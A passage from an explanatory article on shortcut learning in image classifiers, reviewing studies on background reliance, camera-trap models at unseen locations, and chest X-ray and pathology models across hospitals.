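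A few exceptions also made a large difference in experiments on images. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) used stacked images in which the complex half always predicted the label and the simple half did so in 100%, 99% or 95% of training images. Networks relied entirely on the simple half at 100% and scored 0% on the worst group, but they learned the complex half well at 99% and 95%. This doesn't fit easily with the results on artificial data, where networks ignored perfectly predictive features in favour of one that was 95% predictive. Perhaps the artificial features were harder to learn than the images, but neither experiment settles this.

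The strength of the correlation also affects how quickly a network learns it. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that shortcuts were more available when they correlated more strongly with the label. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compared four architectures on Waterbirds and two other datasets to find which layers contribute to shortcut reliance. Early layers mostly contributed to encoding the spurious feature, while late layers mostly contributed to losing the feature that defines the label.

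Simplicity can explain why networks learn the background early. It is less clear why they would still depend on it after hundreds of passes through data with exceptions, since a rule based only on the background gets every exception wrong and training penalises those errors.

### Memorizing the exceptions

A large network can remove the training errors without learning to recognise the animal. It can memorise the exceptions by fitting details that occur only in those images, such as a certain arrangement of twigs. In the two-site example, a network that follows the background at site A gets 900 images right and has to memorise the other 100, while one that follows the animal gets 800 right and has to memorise 200. Both then have no training errors, so the training data alone don't favour either.

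Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, argue that training favours the solution that memorizes less, here the one that uses the background. They prove a version of this for linear classifiers. When such a classifier can fit all its training data, standard training converges in direction to the solution with the smallest weights, and each memorized example needs extra weight on its random details. If the background is a much cleaner signal than the animal, the squared size of the weights for a background solution grows with the number of exceptions (animals on unusual backgrounds), while for an animal solution it grows with the size of the whole dataset. The background solution therefore has smaller weights when there are few enough exceptions.

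Their experiments on Waterbirds varied the size of the classifier, which used between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of features from a fixed, pretrained network. Training weighted the images so that all four groups counted equally, which should discourage use of the background. A small classifier, with 90 combinations, had a worst-group error of 26.6%. Classifiers large enough to fit every training image had a worst-group error of at least 42.4%, even though their average error was lower. In simulations, the disadvantage of large models disappeared when the groups were equally common, as expected if it depends on the exceptions being easy to memorize.

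Small models can fail too. Under ordinary training, without the weighting, Sagawa and colleagues found high worst-group error at every model size. A small model that cannot memorize the exceptions can get them wrong, and if they are rare, this adds little to its average error. The models they tested were small by current standards, so the result may not hold for large pretrained models.

Bayat and colleagues isolate the role of memorization with an example of cows and camels, in which the background matches the animal 90% of the time and is easier to learn. If the images contain no individual details to memorize, the classifier learns the background first, then learns the animal because it can't otherwise fit the exceptions, where the background and animal don't match. When there are such details, the classifier uses them to fit the exceptions, so it can fit the training images without learning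 the animal. For a linear classifier with many such details, they prove that predictions on new images approach the label the background suggests.

That theorem gives the same rule as the one derived for site A, that accuracy on new images equals the match rate, but for a different reason. At site A, following the background was optimal because it was the better clue. In the cow and camel example, the animal would have been enough, and the same classifier without memorization would have been right almost everywhere.

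The original Waterbirds experiments suggest that memorization is only part of the explanation. Sagawa and colleagues trained the same kind of network in three ways, each time minimizing average error.

| Training | Worst-group accuracy, training images | Worst-group accuracy, test images | Average accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 300 passes through the data | 100.0% | 60.0% | 97.3% |
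| Strong penalty on large weights | 35.7% | 21.3% | 95.7% |
| Stopped after one pass | 7.1% | 6.7% | 93.8% |

In the first row, the network has perfect accuracy on rare training images but makes many errors on similar new ones, which looks like memorization. When the other two training methods prevented memorization, worst-group accuracy on new images was even lower, because the network stopped fitting the rare group rather than learning to recognise the birds. The result after one pass also fits the idea that networks learn the background first, but it could have another cause. Less than a quarter of the training birds are waterbirds, so a barely trained network may tend to predict "landbird" regardless of the background. Both tendencies would lower accuracy on waterbirds on land.

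### Small and off-centre objects

A background usually covers more of the image than the object does, which may be another reason it is easy for a classifier to use. Hermann and colleagues tested this with images of a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label. When both colours were equally predictive, a network relied more on whichever shape covered more pixels. When the circle was large enough relative to the square, the network relied more on the circle even if the square's colour predicted the label better. In their Waterbirds images, enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or removing the background's colour all raised accuracy on birds in the wrong setting.

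Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, measured the size and position of objects in ImageNet and found that the object fills about half the image on average and is rarely in a corner. They then built Hard-Spurious-ImageNet to test classifiers on small or off-centre objects. They cut out each object along its annotated box, filled the hole with an image-generation tool, and resized the object. They pasted it into the centre or top right corner of either its own filled-in background or one from a randomly chosen image. The table shows the accuracy of ConvNeXt-Base, the best of the five networks they tested, which scores 85.9% on the unaltered photographs.

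| Share of image covered by the object | Centre, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, own background | Corner, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 59.6% | 20.2% | 50.1% | 15.0% |
| 14% | 74.4% | 50.8% | 70.1% | 46.5% |
| 25% | 79.8% | 67.4% | 76.5% | 60.9% |

Shrinking an object removes detail, so some of the accuracy lost on small objects is not due to reliance on the background. Comparing objects of the same size in the same position avoids this problem. For centred objects, replacing the original background with a random one lowered accuracy by 12 points when the object covered a quarter of the image, and by 39 points when it covered 6%.

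Position mattered less. Moving the object from the centre to the corner lowered accuracy with either background, and a random background lowered accuracy by about the same amount in both positions. The exception was a harder version of the dataset, with ten classes of object, mostly dogs, on backgrounds strongly associated with something else, such as a volleyball court. On this version, even at the largest object size, ConvNeXt-Base scored 45.4% with the object in the centre and 17.0% with it in the corner.

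Fatima and colleagues continued training a different network, ResNet-50, on equal numbers of images from every combination of size, position and background. Its accuracy on the smallest objects in the corner of a random background rose from about 7% to 54%. Blur alone therefore does not explain the low accuracy on small objects. They contained much of the information needed to recognise them, but the original network had not used it. A network first trained on 400 million captioned images and then on ImageNet had the same weakness for small objects on random backgrounds.

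These tests shrink the object after training, so they show mainly that a background learned from ordinary photographs can dominate a network's prediction when the object is small. Weaker evidence suggests that networks also learn to use the background when objects in the training data are small. When Fatima and colleagues erased the objects from ImageNet photographs, a network could still recognise some classes, which tended to have smaller and less central objects. The correlation was weak, and such classes may also have more distinctive surroundings. But if the pattern holds, networks trained on camera-trap photographs may be prone to learning the background, because the animal can be small or off-centre.

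### When the background is useful evidence

A classifier should sometimes use the background. Xiao and colleagues note that people also use context to recognise things, and that it may be necessary when the object is blurry or distorted. In their tests, a network trained on the original photographs needed the background for about 35% of images, meaning that it labelled the full photograph correctly but failed when they pasted the object onto a random background. That figure probably overstates the benefit, since a random background can also mislead the network, and pasting damages the image. The original background seemed to cause an error in only about 3% of the photographs. When new photographs resemble the training data, the background therefore helps the network far more often than it causes an error.

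The value of the background depends on how clear the object is. The calculation for site A assumed that every animal was an equally reliable clue, but suppose instead that half the images are clear and half are blurred. The animal's features are right 99% of the time in clear images and 61% of the time in blurred ones, so they are still right in 80% of images overall. The best classifier for site A now follows the animal in clear images, because odds of 99 to 1 outweigh the background's 9 to 1. In blurred images, the animal gives odds of only about 1.6 to 1, so the classifier follows the background. At a target with match rate $m$, its accuracy is

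$$0.5 \times 0.99 + 0.5 \times m.$$

| Match rate of the target | Best classifier for site A | Animal only |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (site A) | 94.5% | 80% |
| 61% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 74.5% | 80% |
| 10% (site B) | 54.5% | 80% |

Using the background raises accuracy more at site A and lowers it much less at site B than in the earlier version. The animal-only classifier does better only when the match rate is below 61%, rather than 80%, because the background now affects only the blurred images, where the animal's features give the right label 61% of the time. The errors at site B are more concentrated in the blurred images, of which the classifier labels only 10% correctly, compared with about 99% of the clear ones.

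## How well do wildlife classifiers work at camera locations they have not seen?

In the two-site example, the best classifier for site A fell from 90% accuracy to 10% at site B because the links between animal and ground were reversed. Accuracy rarely drops that much at a new camera location. To measure the actual drop, researchers train a classifier on images from some cameras and test it on images from others, a design that Beery and colleagues introduced for camera traps in 2018.

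### The original experiment

Beery and colleagues started with 243,187 images from 140 cameras and randomly picked 20 cameras in the American Southwest. These supplied 57,868 images, covering 15 kinds of animal as well as empty frames.

They set aside nine random locations for testing and one more for choosing between versions of a model. The other ten locations supplied 13,553 training images from even days and 15,827 test images from odd days. Alternating the days limited seasonal differences, but it also made the test at familiar cameras about as easy as possible, because light and vegetation change little from one day to the next. The measured gap is therefore the difference between performance at new cameras and performance at familiar ones under nearly ideal conditions.

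The classifier was Inception-v3, a network pretrained on ImageNet. In one version of the experiment it received whole images, and in another it received only the contents of boxes that people had drawn around the animals. The table gives the share of images it labelled incorrectly, excluding empty frames.

| | Seen locations | Unseen locations | Difference | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
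| Whole images | 19.06% | 41.04% | 22.0 points | 115% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% | 11.4 points | 140% |

Cropping halved the percentage-point gap in error between seen and unseen locations, but it made the relative increase larger because it removed 57% of the errors at seen locations and only 52% at unseen ones. For an ecologist with photographs from a new camera, the absolute error matters most, and cropping reduced it from two images in five to one in five. The relative increase matters to developers who want to predict the error at a new camera from a test at old ones, and cropping did not make that prediction more reliable.

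The large improvement at seen locations suggests that cropping helps in some way besides hiding the background. The network shrinks every input to 299 by 299 pixels, so a distant animal loses most of its detail unless the image is cropped around it first. Preserving that detail would help at any camera.

Adding training images from the same ten cameras improved accuracy at unseen locations only slightly. When Beery and colleagues trained on a quarter, half and all of the cropped images, accuracy was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4%. It also stayed about the same as they increased the number of training locations from two to ten, although they expected far more than ten to narrow the gap between seen and unseen locations. They estimated that a classifier needs about 10,000 training images of a species to reach the same error rate at unseen locations as it reaches with 500 at seen ones. This estimate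 is rough because it comes from trend lines that fit the individual species poorly.

Performance dropped less at unseen locations for finding animals than for identifying them. Beery and colleagues also trained detectors, which draw a box around each animal, and scored them by mean average precision, which rewards finding every animal with few false alarms. The score fell from about 77% at seen locations to 71% at unseen ones. When the detectors could use the clearest frame from each burst of photographs, it fell only from about 85% to 84%.

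### New scenes, species mixes and harder images

Beery and colleagues' two test sets had similar overall species frequencies, so most of the increase in error must come from higher error rates on individual species rather than from a larger share of hard species. This does not explain why each species became harder to identify.

Accuracy may fall at new cameras because the species mix varies from camera to camera. Suppose one training camera records 90% deer and another 90% foxes, with equally many images from each. A classifier that recognises the two scenes can predict the usual species at each and be right 90% of the time. At two new cameras with the same majorities, deer and foxes are again equally common overall, but the classifier can't tell from the scene which species is in the majority. If it relies on the animal's features instead, which were right in 80% of images in the earlier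 example, its accuracy drops from 90% to 80%. This drop comes only from losing a clue that was valid at the old cameras. If the new fox camera looks like the old deer camera, the scene also misleads the classifier, and the drop is larger.

The nine test locations may also have been harder than the ten training locations. *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) tested nine models on both test sets without training them at any of the 20 locations. Both sets were equally unfamiliar to these models, yet all nine scored lower on the locations that Beery and colleagues had reserved for testing, by 3.5 to 11.7 percentage points. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, scored 39.1% on images from the training locations and 34.7% on images from the reserved ones. All nine models build on CLIP or its training method, so their results are not independent, and small differences in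 species mix may have contributed to the drop. Even so, some of the original gap probably reflects harder images rather than new scenes.

Santamaria and colleagues also trained newer models on images from the original ten training locations, so their results can be compared fairly directly with the 2018 results. These models included WildCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to camera traps, and their own model, WildIng, which combines the image with a written description of it.

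| Model, using cropped images | Error at seen locations | Error at unseen locations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (2018) | 8.1% | 19.6% | 11.4 points |
| CLIP with a new final layer | 21.9% | 32.8% | 10.9 points |
| WildIng | 15.9% | 24.2% | 8.3 points |
| WildCLIP | 8.3% | 15.5% | 7.2 points |

WildCLIP had almost the same error rate as the 2018 network at seen locations, but made about four fewer errors per hundred images at unseen ones. Both studies used the same locations but slightly different images. Santamaria and colleagues cropped theirs with MegaDetector, a widely used program that finds animals without identifying their species, and left out images in which it found none. Some of the omitted images may have shown animals that were hard to see.

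### iWildCam and rare species

With only nine or ten cameras in each test, a few unusual locations can change the result. Koh and colleagues used far more cameras for the camera-trap part of their WILDS benchmark, adapted from the iWildCam 2020 collection. Their version has 203,029 images from 323 cameras in several countries. Each image has one of 182 possible labels, including "empty", which applies to about a third of the images.

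Koh and colleagues divided the cameras at random. The training set has 129,809 images from 243 cameras, and the main test set has 42,791 images from 48 others. Another 32 cameras are for tuning models. A second test set measures accuracy at seen cameras, using 8,154 images from the training cameras taken on days not in the training set.

The main score is macro F1. For each species, precision $P$ is the share of the model's predictions of that species that are correct, and recall $R$ is the share of that species' images that the model identifies. The F1 score combines them as

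$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

and macro F1 is the plain average over species. A species with ten images counts as much as one with thousands. Koh and colleagues chose this score because rare species are often the ones that conservationists most need to monitor.

A baseline ResNet-50 with ordinary training had a macro F1 of 47.0 at seen cameras and 31.0 at unseen ones. Its average accuracy fell much less, from 75.7% to 71.6%. Average accuracy depends mostly on empty images and common species, so this difference suggests that the classifier got worse mainly on rarer species. Macro F1 may also have dropped because the two test sets contain different species, since it averages over whichever species are present.

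Even with this many cameras, the choice of cameras affects the score considerably. On the 32 tuning cameras, which were also absent from training, the same model reached 62.7% accuracy and a macro F1 of 37.4. Its accuracy differed by 9 points between two random sets of unseen cameras, compared with 4 points between the seen and unseen test sets. Koh and colleagues attribute this partly to differences in the species and in the share of empty images. They expected the macro F1 gap to remain if the test images were the same in both conditions, but did not run that comparison.

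Scores at the unseen cameras have since improved. The benchmark-tracking website Wizwand, in *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*, lists a best macro F1 of 46, from FLYP, a method for fine-tuning (further training) models already trained on images and captions. A large network with ordinary training scored 41.4, so a special training method was not needed for much of the improvement over 31.0. These results date from December 2022 and the newest entries on the list from August 2023, so more recent models may do better.

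Wizwand's *WILDS-iWildCam* lists 59.9 as the best score for seen cameras, 14 points above the best for unseen cameras. The two scores may come from different models, so the difference is only a rough guide to the current gap. It is close to the original gap of 16 points, but newer models score about as well at unseen cameras as the original baseline did at seen ones.

### New regions

Moving a classifier to another continent changes the species as well as the scenes. Santamaria and colleagues trained models on images from the Serengeti and tested them on Beery and colleagues' images from the American Southwest. One model, CLIP with a small trainable part called an adapter, scored 84.8% on other Serengeti images and 16.2% on images from the nine American test locations.

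Little of that 69-point drop can be confidently attributed to the background, because the tests also differ in their species. The Serengeti test has 46 classes and the American one has 16, many of them animals that the adapter had never seen. The models can attempt such species because they compare the image with a written name or description. A better comparison tests CLIP on the same American images with and without Serengeti training. It scored 34.7% without the training and 18.5 points lower after being adapted to the Serengeti. The same kind of adapter also lowered the accuracy of two related models.

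WildIng is designed to avoid this by using text that should apply in any landscape. One language model writes descriptions of each species, and another model describes the animal in the photograph. WildIng measures how well the species descriptions match both the photograph and the second model's description of it, then averages the two results. After training on the Serengeti, it scored 50.1% on the first American test set and 40.0% on the second. Long-CLIP, the model it builds on, scored 42.4% and 37.6% with no Serengeti training, so WildIng improved on it by 7.7 points on the first set and only 2.4 on the second.

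*SATOYAMACT* (Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues, 2026) studied shifts over shorter distances, among three regions of Japan where farmland and forest meet. The dataset has 12,642 cropped images, about three quarters of them in night-time infrared. The images from Mie are photographs, while those from Shizuoka and Wakayama are video frames. The researchers held out each region in turn, trained on the other two, and tested on the five most common species. They used both a simple classifier on top of BioCLIP (a model trained on biological images) and a separate, fully fine-tuned network.

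| Region left out of training | Medium | Simple classifier on BioCLIP | Fully fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mie | Photographs | 83.9% | 88.4% |
| Shizuoka | Video | 81.6% | 95.7% |
| Wakayama | Video | 59.3% | 72.5% |

When Inoshita and colleagues used only video, the fine-tuned network scored 72.2% in Wakayama and 93.5% in Shizuoka, close to the results with photographs included. The difference between photographs and video therefore does not explain the low accuracy in Wakayama. The researchers concluded that the difficulty is inherent in the data, because Wakayama was the hardest region with every model and training method they tried.

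The researchers also ran tests within Wakayama, where cameras stood at several points, including a field, a pond and a conifer stand. They left out one point at a time and trained on the others. The fine-tuned network scored between 78.4% and 97.5% at the left-out points, compared with 72.5% across Wakayama after training in the other regions. The images therefore contain enough information for a network to do better if it has trained at nearby cameras. Those cameras also share Wakayama's equipment and more of its species mix, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of scenery. Mie's images, for instance, are mostly of raccoon dogs, while Wakayama's are mostly of sika deer and wild boar. Nearby training helped the simple classifier less consistently, with scores between 47.2% and 76.0% at the left-out points.

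Inoshita and colleagues tested the effect of lighting using only images of sika deer, so that differences between species could not affect the result. A classifier trained on daytime colour images recognised 63% of the deer in night-time infrared images, while one trained on infrared recognised 75% of the deer in daytime colour images. These figures suggest that moving from colour to infrared is harder than the reverse, but without each classifier's score on the type of image it was trained on, we can't tell how much performance it lost.

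### Training on uncertain labels

Volunteers label many camera-trap datasets, and developers often discard images on which the volunteers disagree. These images tend to show partial, distant or poorly lit animals. Keeping them might help a classifier at new locations by making the training images more varied, but it would also add some wrong labels. Hockerts, Stewart and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty*, using images from Laikipia County in Kenya. They set the agreement required to accept a label at 100%, 90% or 66% of volunteers, and trained with up to 700 images per species. Experts labeled the test images.

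Within the Kenyan dataset, the loosest rule gave the best overall accuracy, especially on images that volunteers found hard. To study transfer, Hockerts and colleagues trained networks on Serengeti images under either the 100% or the 66% rule, then fine-tuned them on Kenyan images. The rule used for the Serengeti labels had no consistent effect on accuracy in Kenya. This is weak evidence about unseen locations, because every network had trained on Kenyan images before the test, and that fine-tuning may have erased an effect of the Serengeti rule.

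### Models released for field use

Ecologists who download a model often have only its developers' accuracy figures to judge it by. Fergus, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *Democratising Camera Trap AI*, released a detector for common British mammals and birds, trained on 80% of a dataset of 48,165 labelled examples. It reached a mean average precision of 0.984 out of 1, but the test images came from the same pool of sites and cameras as the training images. The researchers also did not split the images by date, so the training and test sets could include very similar photographs.

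They also reported that the detector's average confidence was at least 0.95 for every species. High confidence is poor evidence of accuracy at a new site. In Wakayama, a classifier labelled some hares, boars and raccoon dogs as deer with about 97% to 99% confidence. Fergus and colleagues expect the detector's precision to stay above 0.9 at most British sites, but they say they have not shown this and that testing at new sites is the most important next step.

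A related model did much worse at new sites. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) tested a detector with the same architecture as the British one, but trained on African animals, using images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi that were independent of its training data. It named the correct species in 54.7% of images and found no animal in about a quarter of them. The two detectors' scores aren't directly comparable, because the detectors had different training data and species, and one score measures accuracy while the other measures precision. Still, the African result gives a reason to doubt that a high score at familiar sites will carry over to new ones.

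SpeciesNet, Google's global classifier, was trained on more than 65 million images and can assign over 2,000 labels. It uses MegaDetector to find the animal, takes the country into account, and gives a broader label, such as a family, when its confidence in the species is low. On the same African images, Fergus found that SpeciesNet named the correct species 53.0% of the time, compared with 90.1% for a model fine-tuned for the region. In Fergus's British test of 20,212 images, the figures were 59.0% for SpeciesNet and 88.8% for a regional model.

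These scores count broader labels as errors, which is reasonable for a system that must alert rangers to a particular species. SpeciesNet gave a species name for only 57% of the African images, and 93.6% of those names were correct. For another 31.7%, it gave a correct but broader label, such as the cattle and antelope family for a buffalo. Only about 11% of the images received a wrong animal label. Its species accuracy varied by place and was just 34.2% in the Malawian woodland. Fergus chose the African sites because they were new to the regional model, but SpeciesNet may have trained on images from some of them. If it did, its accuracy at new locations could be lower.

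## How well do medical image classifiers carry over between hospitals?

Hospitals take images of much the same things, such as chests and slices of tissue, but their equipment, procedures and patients differ. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues tested whether a pneumonia classifier trained at one hospital works at another. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from Indiana University's patient-care network.

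They trained a network on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai, or both. Their main score was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | External test | AUC on new images from the training hospitals | AUC on the external test | Significant drop? |
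|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 0.750 | 0.695 | Yes |
| NIH | Indiana | 0.750 | 0.725 | No |
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 0.802 | 0.717 | Yes |
| Mount Sinai | Indiana | 0.802 | 0.756 | No |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | Indiana | 0.931 | 0.815 | Yes |

Performance was significantly worse at the external hospital in three of the five comparisons. The other two are weak evidence of successful transfer, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images. For the network trained at NIH, the 95% confidence interval at Indiana ran from 0.644 to 0.807, which is consistent with a substantial drop.

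Some hospitals' images may also be harder to classify than others', so it helps to compare two networks on the same images. At Mount Sinai, the network trained there scored 0.802 and the one trained at NIH scored 0.695, a difference of 0.107. At NIH, the network trained there scored only 0.033 higher than the one from Mount Sinai. Labelling may explain part of these differences. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist raised it as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two hospitals used. A network trained elsewhere was therefore trained on a somewhat different definition of the disease.

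### How pooling hospitals links the site to the disease

Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images but only 1.2% of NIH's. Pooling two such datasets makes the hospital a clue to the disease, a link that neither dataset has on its own, as with the meadow and snowfield cameras.

Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 10,000 X-rays, and 900 patients at A and 100 at B have pneumonia. In the pooled data, 90% of sick patients come from A, compared with 48% of healthy ones (9,100 of 19,000). If lungs with the same diagnosis look alike at both hospitals, the odds of pneumonia given the lungs and the hospital $s$ are

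$$\frac{p(\text{sick} | \text{lungs}, s)}{p(\text{healthy} | \text{lungs}, s)} = \frac{p(\text{lungs} | \text{sick})}{p(\text{lungs} | \text{healthy})} \times \frac{p(\text{sick} | s)}{p(\text{healthy} | s)}.$$

The last factor is about 0.099 at A and 0.010 at B, so for the same lungs, the odds of pneumonia are about ten times as high at A. With the real rates at Mount Sinai and NIH, the ratio is about 43. A network that takes into account which hospital an image came from makes the best predictions for new patients at these two hospitals, just as the best classifier for site A used the ground.

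One can also calculate how well a classifier would score if it ignored the lungs and ranked every image from A above every image from B. In a random pair of one sick and one healthy patient, it is right if the sick patient is from A and the healthy one from B, and it has to guess if both are from the same hospital. This works out to

$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p(A | \text{sick}) + p(B | \text{healthy})\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.90 + 0.52) = 0.71.$$

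For Mount Sinai and NIH, the two shares are 91% and 80%, which gives about 0.86. Zech and colleagues ran this test on their pooled test images and got 0.861. A classifier that used no information about the lungs therefore scored higher than either single-hospital network did on its own hospital's images.

A network trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.59% of Indiana images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray to mark left or right, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average 36 of them were each enough to do this with at least 95% confidence.

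The network trained on both hospitals seems to have used this information. Its AUC was 0.931 on the pooled test images, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, about the same as the networks trained at each hospital separately. The high pooled score came mostly from ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients. To catch 95% of pneumonia cases, the network had to flag 29% of the images without pneumonia in the pooled test set, 55% in the Mount Sinai set alone and 77% in the NIH set alone.

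The same problem can arise inside one hospital. A network correctly identified whether portable X-rays came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department for all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), and the researchers later discovered that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers.

### Varying the disease rate

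The hospitals differ in more than disease rates, so Zech and colleagues also ran an experiment that controlled the rates. They drew five samples, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. In every sample, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of cases from each hospital varied. The values in the table's column for the hospital alone come from the formula above, assuming that the test images had the same disease rates as the sample.

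| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC from the hospital alone | Network's AUC, same two hospitals | Network's AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal rates, the network did about as well at Indiana as at the two training hospitals. With unequal rates, its performance at the training hospitals improved, and it did significantly worse at Indiana than at those two. This is good evidence that pooling inflates the score on familiar hospitals, but weaker evidence that it harms performance at a new one, because the confidence intervals at Indiana are wide (0.552 to 0.730 for the sample in the first row and 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced sample).

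The network trained on all the NIH and Mount Sinai data scored highest at Indiana, with 0.815, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for the networks trained on data from one hospital. The confidence intervals for these scores overlap too, but the extra data may have helped more than the misleading link hurt.

### When a second hospital lowers accuracy

*When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested this trade-off on a larger scale. The researchers used four public chest X-ray datasets, each with 100,000 to 243,000 images, and nine labels, including pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and "no finding". For each label, they trained one network on a single dataset and another on that dataset plus a second one. They tested both networks on new images from both sources. This setup favours adding data because the extra images come from one of the hospitals in the test.

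The score was worst-group accuracy over four groups: patients with and without the label at each of the two hospitals. Adding the second hospital's data lowered it in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%).

The researchers attribute this to the new correlation between hospital and disease. A network that relied only on that correlation would label every patient at the hospital with more disease as sick and every patient at the other as healthy. It would be right only about the sick patients at the first hospital and the healthy patients at the second. In 37 of the 47 comparisons where worst-group accuracy fell, accuracy rose on these patients and fell on the others. If the network had instead learned to use the lungs better, its accuracy on the others would not be expected to fall.

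In 44 of the 47 cases where adding data hurt, the worst group was also one for which the shortcut gives the wrong label. This is weaker evidence, because the same was true in 48 of the 61 comparisons where adding data did not hurt.

Two further experiments support the explanation:

- When Compton and colleagues cut the combined dataset to the size of the original one, adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 51% of comparisons. The larger number of images had been hiding some of the damage.
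- When they discarded healthy patients from the hospital with less disease until the two rates matched, worst-group accuracy improved in 45 of the 47 cases, compared with simple pooling. In 33 of those 45, it was also better than with one hospital.

The second result could have another cause. Discarding healthy patients makes disease more common in the training data, which can lead a network to miss fewer sick patients whether or not it had been using the hospital to predict disease. The pattern in the 37 comparisons points more specifically to that shortcut.

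The effect varied by disease. Extra data almost always helped with an enlarged heart but rarely helped with pneumonia, even though the rates of both differed considerably between hospitals. The researchers suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to recognise, so the network relies less on the hospital as a clue. Similarly, the best classifier for site A used the ground only when the animal was blurred.

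Removing the visible marks of a hospital would probably not solve the problem. Networks trained only to recognise disease had internal features that distinguished the hospitals almost perfectly, including hospitals absent from their training data. Another network was given only a patch of 8 by 8 pixels from the centre of each X-ray. It distinguished two of the datasets from the other two with 99.6% accuracy and identified the correct dataset among all four 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

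### Tissue slides

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of stained tissue, whose colours vary with the laboratory's dyes and procedures and with the scanner that digitizes the slide. For several years, a standard test of transfer between hospitals was Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node slides from breast-cancer patients at five Dutch hospitals. Koh and colleagues included a version in the WILDS benchmark, in which a network is trained to find tumours in small image patches from three hospitals and tested on patches from another. Their baseline network scored 93.2% on new images from the training hospitals and 70.3% on images from the test hospital.

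Most current work starts from pathology foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many slides and reused for many tasks. The model converts each small patch of a slide, or tile, into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that summarises the tile. Developers can then train a simple classifier on the embeddings with relatively few labels. If the embeddings reflect the hospital more strongly than the tissue, every classifier trained on them may rely on differences between hospitals.

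This effect can be strong, as the Camelyon slides from five hospitals show. Three of the hospitals used the same scanner model, and the other two each used a different one. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) examined the embeddings from one foundation model, Phikon-v2. The three hospitals with the same scanner model formed a single cluster, and each of the other two formed its own. The clusters had essentially no relation to whether the tissue contained a tumour.

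### The robustness index

To measure how far the hospital dominates, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, looked at which tiles have similar embeddings. For each tile, they found its 50 nearest neighbours, then computed

$$R = \frac{\text{number of neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{number of neighbours from the same hospital}},$$

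with both counts summed over all tiles. If a typical tile shares its cancer type with 30 neighbours and its hospital with 40, the robustness index is 0.75. An index above 1 means that similar embeddings are more likely to share a cancer type than a hospital.

"Current Pathology Foundation Models Are Unrobust to Medical Center Differences" tested ten models on 2,000 tiles covering five cancer types and five medical centres. It gave each model a robustness index, which is above 1 when the model's embeddings reflect biological features more strongly than the medical centre. Only Virchow2 had an index above 1, at 1.2, and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. A simple classifier could identify the medical centre from Phikon-v2's embeddings with 99.3% accuracy, and the cancer type with 83.0%.

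The hospital also contributed to errors. The researchers assigned each tile the most common cancer type among its neighbours, then examined the neighbours that led to wrong answers. If the hospital had no influence, about a fifth of these neighbours would come from the tile's own hospital, since there were five hospitals. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

This version of the index counts neighbours that share both the cancer type and the hospital, although they don't reveal which of the two made the embeddings similar. PathoROB, a later benchmark, counts only neighbours that share exactly one:

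$$\text{RI} = \frac{SO}{SO + OS}$$

Here $SO$ is the number of neighbours from another hospital with the same tissue class, and $OS$ is the number from the same hospital with a different tissue class. If $SO$ is 6 and $OS$ is 2, the index is 0.75. The index runs from 0 to 1, so its values are not comparable with de Jong and colleagues' ratio.

PathoROB, a benchmark that de Jong and other researchers published in June 2026, covers 28 tissue classes from 34 medical centres. Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) summarize its results in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*: the 20 foundation models tested had robustness indices from 0.463 to 0.877, and none was fully robust. Models with more training data tended to score higher (correlation 0.692). Standardizing the stain colours and correcting the embeddings for differences between hospitals did not fully solve the problem, even in combination.

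### Raising the index

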